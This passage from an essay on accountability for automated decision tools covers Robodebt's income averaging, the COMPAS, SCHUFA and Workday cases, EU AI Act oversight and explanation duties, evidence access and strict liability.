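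The scheme calculated people's income incorrectly. Under Australian law, welfare payments depend on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had figures for longer periods, which the scheme divided evenly. Suppose someone worked for half the year, earned A$26,000, and claimed a benefit only while she was out of work. Dividing a full-year figure evenly would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was on the benefit and earned nothing.

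| Earnings per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500 throughout. Based on the averaged figure, she was entitled to only A$50, so she appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she is billed A$6,435 when she owes nothing.

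Using an average was a value judgement about how much evidence is enough. It would find some real debts cheaply but also produce false ones, and someone had to think this was acceptable. Deciding who should have to clear up the uncertainty was another value judgement. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers used to talk to recipients, examine their files and, where necessary, use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, officials treated the tax data as good enough unless the recipient disproved them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department could have demanded the same documents itself.

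Robodebt could raise a debt without anyone approving it, so it was not always a decision tool in the strict sense. The scheme shifted investigation, which had been the compliance officers' main safeguard, from the officers to the people who supposedly owed the money. An officer who still dealt with recipients could explain how to upload a payslip. But she had not chosen income averaging and could not abolish it, so blaming her for the debts would have made her a moral crumple zone.

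The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In her overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that one can see welfare as support that many citizens will need at some time and provide it willingly, or see its recipients as a cost to cut. She thought Robodebt showed the second attitude. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. To establish who did what, it obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It relied heavily on old emails and briefings because direct evidence was scarce. Few people with a complaint about a decision tool will have an inquiry with those resources to investigate it.

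Robodebt clearly fails the tracking test. Two people with the same annual income got the same averaged figure, even if one had earned it steadily and the other had earned it all before she claimed. The legal reason for reducing a payment could change completely without changing the calculation. Under strict answerability, the department also clearly owed recipients an answer, whether or not any official was at fault. The government controlled the scheme and expected to save money from it, and the department could have taken the obvious precaution of asking employers, as it had for years.

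The Australian state has accepted much of this responsibility as an organisation. After the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, the state agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and a further A$475 million in compensation in 2025.

Holding individuals to account has been much harder. A sealed chapter of the report recommended that the authorities consider civil and criminal action against certain people. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), to which Holmes had referred six people, at first declined to investigate them. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC said the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that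 the NACC itself had no power to impose sanctions.

The NACC later reversed its decision and published its findings in March 2026. The six people it examined were five officials and Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. It cleared Morrison and three of the officials. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* explains that Morrison had received misleading advice, and that the NACC attributed his failure to realise this to shortcomings in the departments. That may well be a fair excuse for him, but it is also how responsibility gets lost among many people, because the NACC cleared most of the officials too.

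NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The NACC concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to establish that either had committed a criminal offence. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and that she called the decision not to pursue charges "grossly disappointing".

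Both corruption findings were for deceiving other officials, not for deciding that an average was enough evidence of a debt or that the person who received the bill should have to prove it wrong.

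## What the law asks of operators, deployers and developers

Australia agreed to compensate Robodebt's victims in 2020, years before any inquiry established what individual officials had done. The law can often provide a remedy without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame, even when everyone has a good excuse. An employer can owe damages for a wrong its staff committed at work, even if the employer took every care. A court can rule against a hiring practice that nobody meant to be unfair, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product without having been negligent.

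Not all of these rules cover a tool's values. If Susan's tool swaps two applicants' files, it has made an error, which courts are used to handling. But if it gives skill a weight of 0.7, it is working as its developer intended, so an applicant who objects to the weight needs a rule that lets him challenge a judgement rather than a mistake.

### Rules that rely on the person who decides

Many laws on decision tools require a person to make the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had rated high-risk. The tool's developer treated its weights as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score he could not examine. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers and public records used to produce it. But it ruled that a judge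 may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also include warnings that the weights are secret and that studies have questioned how such tools classify minority offenders.

Loomis could therefore correct an error, such as an arrest that never happened, but could not dispute how much an arrest should count. A judge who reads the warnings learns that the tool may contain a troubling value judgement, but not what it is or how to allow for it. She can also give independent reasons for six years in prison even if she would have chosen five without the score.

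California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, software there may not refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The refusals in the PxDx suit came earlier, but a medical director who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly satisfy this rule. The rule addresses the software's values as well as its errors, because the clinician must judge for herself what the patient needs. However, it sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which federal law mostly governs.

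The European Union's AI Act divides duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and credit, between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

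Susan's company would break Article 26 if it gave her 800 applications a day and no power to suspend the tool. It is less clear that Article 14 or Article 26 would entitle her to see the tool's weights. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a preference for skill over continuity is not a malfunction and usually does not threaten anyone's rights. Article 14 would help her more if the weight discriminated against women.

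These duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### Looking past the signature

If the law regulates only the final decision, a company whose scores influence that decision can say that it decides nothing. When a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for the reason. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

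OQ relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

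In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also noted that a narrower reading would create a gap. SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, while the bank would owe her one but generally wouldn't have the information to provide it.

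The judgment is based on who influences a decision rather than who signs it, which is close to what Zeiser's account of authorship requires. But MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the agency's legal position now depends on its customers' behaviour. If banks treated the score as one consideration among several, producing it might not be a decision. The ruling may also not extend to the developer of a hiring tool, because the GDPR places these duties on whoever determines why and how to use personal data. A credit agency determines that for itself, but a firm that runs software on an employer's instructions may not.

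American courts are considering a similar question in a case against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

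In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. American discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that a developer can be an agent if employers have handed it part of their traditional job of choosing staff. She had asked Workday about an imaginary developer that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who went to a historically Black college, but doesn't tell them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought nobody would be liable without agency liability, and she called this "the very gap" that the rule about agents exists to fill.

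Her example resembles April's case, except that in April's the developer doesn't know either. Intentional discrimination would then be impossible to prove against anyone, so April would have to rely on "disparate impact", which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) notes that only the disparate-impact claims against Workday survived the 2024 ruling. It also reports that a 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, though people can still bring them privately.

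Disparate-impact law comes closer than most rules to requiring employers to defend a tool's values. Once an applicant shows that a practice disadvantages a group such as women, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If a hiring tool favours unbroken work histories, for example, the employer would have to argue in court that they deserve the weight the tool gives them.

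Getting that far is difficult when the value affects a group that the law doesn't protect. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply, and each has a 20% chance of an interview, except that the tool cuts carers' chance to 17%. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men are carers, women get 1,910 interviews and men get 1,970. Women's success rate is then 97% of men's, while American regulators have long used a rule of thumb of looking for a figure below 80%. The difference of 60 interviews could also easily be due to chance. The penalty means that 120 of the 4,000 carers miss out on an interview, but it would barely show up in a comparison of women with men.

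Lin distinguished an agent from a tool such as a spreadsheet, whose maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out the older ones. Chang thinks the test should be how much weight the software has in the decision. A developer would be an agent if recruiters were free to reject its software's recommendations but almost never did. A publisher who releases a model for anyone to download would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. Under this test, the developer of Susan's software would be more likely to be liable if her company gave her 36 seconds for each application and she approved nearly everything. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the test makes one party's liability depend on another's behavior.

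No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In June 2026 Lin ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. It says that it is a software vendor and that recruiters at each employer made all the decisions about whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

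### What an explanation must contain

A person who can't show discrimination may still have a right to know how a tool affected her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered the case of CK, a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

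The CJEU held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, however complex the system is. A complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to disclose it to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see, a procedure that was not available to Loomis.

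This kind of explanation can reveal a value judgement. If Susan's company tells candidate B how many more points for skill, or how many more for continuity, would have put him ahead of A, he can work out how the tool weighted one against the other. If the company mentions only skill, he learns how he could have won but not how the tool weighted the two. Either way, the company does not have to say why the weighting was right or who chose it.

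Article 22 of the GDPR and the related right to an explanation apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, or to scores that others follow closely. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader, covering significant decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86's starting date is less clear because it is in a different chapter from the duties the EU has postponed, but it will have little effect before the rules on high-risk systems apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that GDPR amendments proposed in the same package were still under negotiation.

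### Who holds the evidence

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, but the developer usually knows more about how the tool works. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes decisions that emerge from a chain of suppliers, each of which holds part of the record. A company's own logs often show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. If a supplier has updated the tool since it rejected someone, nobody may be able to reconstruct that decision.

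The AI Act partly addresses this problem. It requires providers to supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output, and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But an applicant who first suspects discrimination a year after the decision may find that the deployer has already deleted the log.

The evidence in the Workday case is split between organisations, and the applicants have struggled to get it from any of them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that legal privilege protected the results because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday did not have to produce some other data, largely because its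 contracts left ownership and control of that data with its customers. In November, Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people who joined the claim.

Workday may be right about that. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also says that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But an applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether the employer had switched the feature on. There is also good reason for legal privilege, since companies might test their tools less if they had to give every result to their opponents. However, privilege may keep the best evidence about a tool's values out of court.

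In 2022 the European Commission proposed a partial solution, an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had been at fault, courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For now, a careful deployer has to solve the problem by contract, for example by refusing to buy a tool unless the developer agrees to keep a record of every version and explain past results.

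Even a complete record might show only that a program fitted the weight to past hiring. If nobody ever had a reason to think 0.7 was right, the record would not contain one.

### Strict liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or weren't at fault. The engineer who fitted Susan's tool therefore couldn't blame the tool, but he could still say that he had no way of knowing how her company would use the scores.

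Strict liability removes more of these excuses, because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies it to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

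If a mole classifier missed a patient's cancer, the patient could use these rules. If the developer had left the cut-off at 50%, a court might well find that patients are entitled to expect a tool that treats a missed cancer as worse than a needless biopsy. The court would have more trouble choosing between cut-offs of 4.8% and 16.7%, since sensible doctors could defend either. The directive can therefore impose liability for a plainly unreasonable value judgement, but probably not for one that is merely open to dispute. It would not help Susan's applicants, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble says that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

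A legislature could extend strict liability to such cases, and to deployers as well as developers. The best argument for this is that it would compensate people who cannot get the evidence to prove fault. It would also give companies a reason to find out what a tool does before somebody sues. Under a negligence rule, a company that never asks for the tool's weights may have an excuse, but under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm anyway.

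But under strict liability, a company may decide to pay for harm rather than prevent it. Suppose Susan's tool saves 1,700 hours of work, worth $68,000, and unfairly denies 60 carers an interview, a loss of $2,000 each. The harm is $120,000, more than the tool saves, so the company should change the tool or give it up. It would do so if all 60 carers claimed. If only 5% claimed, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, the company would pay $6,000 and keep the tool. Higher damages could correct this in principle, but to set them a court would need to know how many people had not complained.

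Liability can also change a tool's values without anyone choosing the new ones. A mole classifier's best cut-off depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a miss. A developer who cares only about its legal bills will weigh the damages it expects to pay instead. If courts award €200,000 for a missed cancer and €2,000 for a needless biopsy, the cut-off falls to about a 1% chance of cancer. If they award nothing for needless biopsies, it falls to zero, and the tool flags every mole. Doctors would not buy such a tool, so the market sets some limit. Within that limit, damages that judges assessed for one patient's lost earnings can still affect how many healthy people have biopsies.

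The duty to pay can also fall on someone who had no part in the decision. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates contracts with its customers over who bears this sort of legal cost, and regards this as the proper way to share it. That seems right for compensation, because a carer who is compensated has little reason to mind whether the employer, the developer or an insurer paid. But if he wants to know why three years looking after his father counted against him, he needs someone who can answer for the weight given to those years, and a contract that shifts the cost doesn't provide that person.
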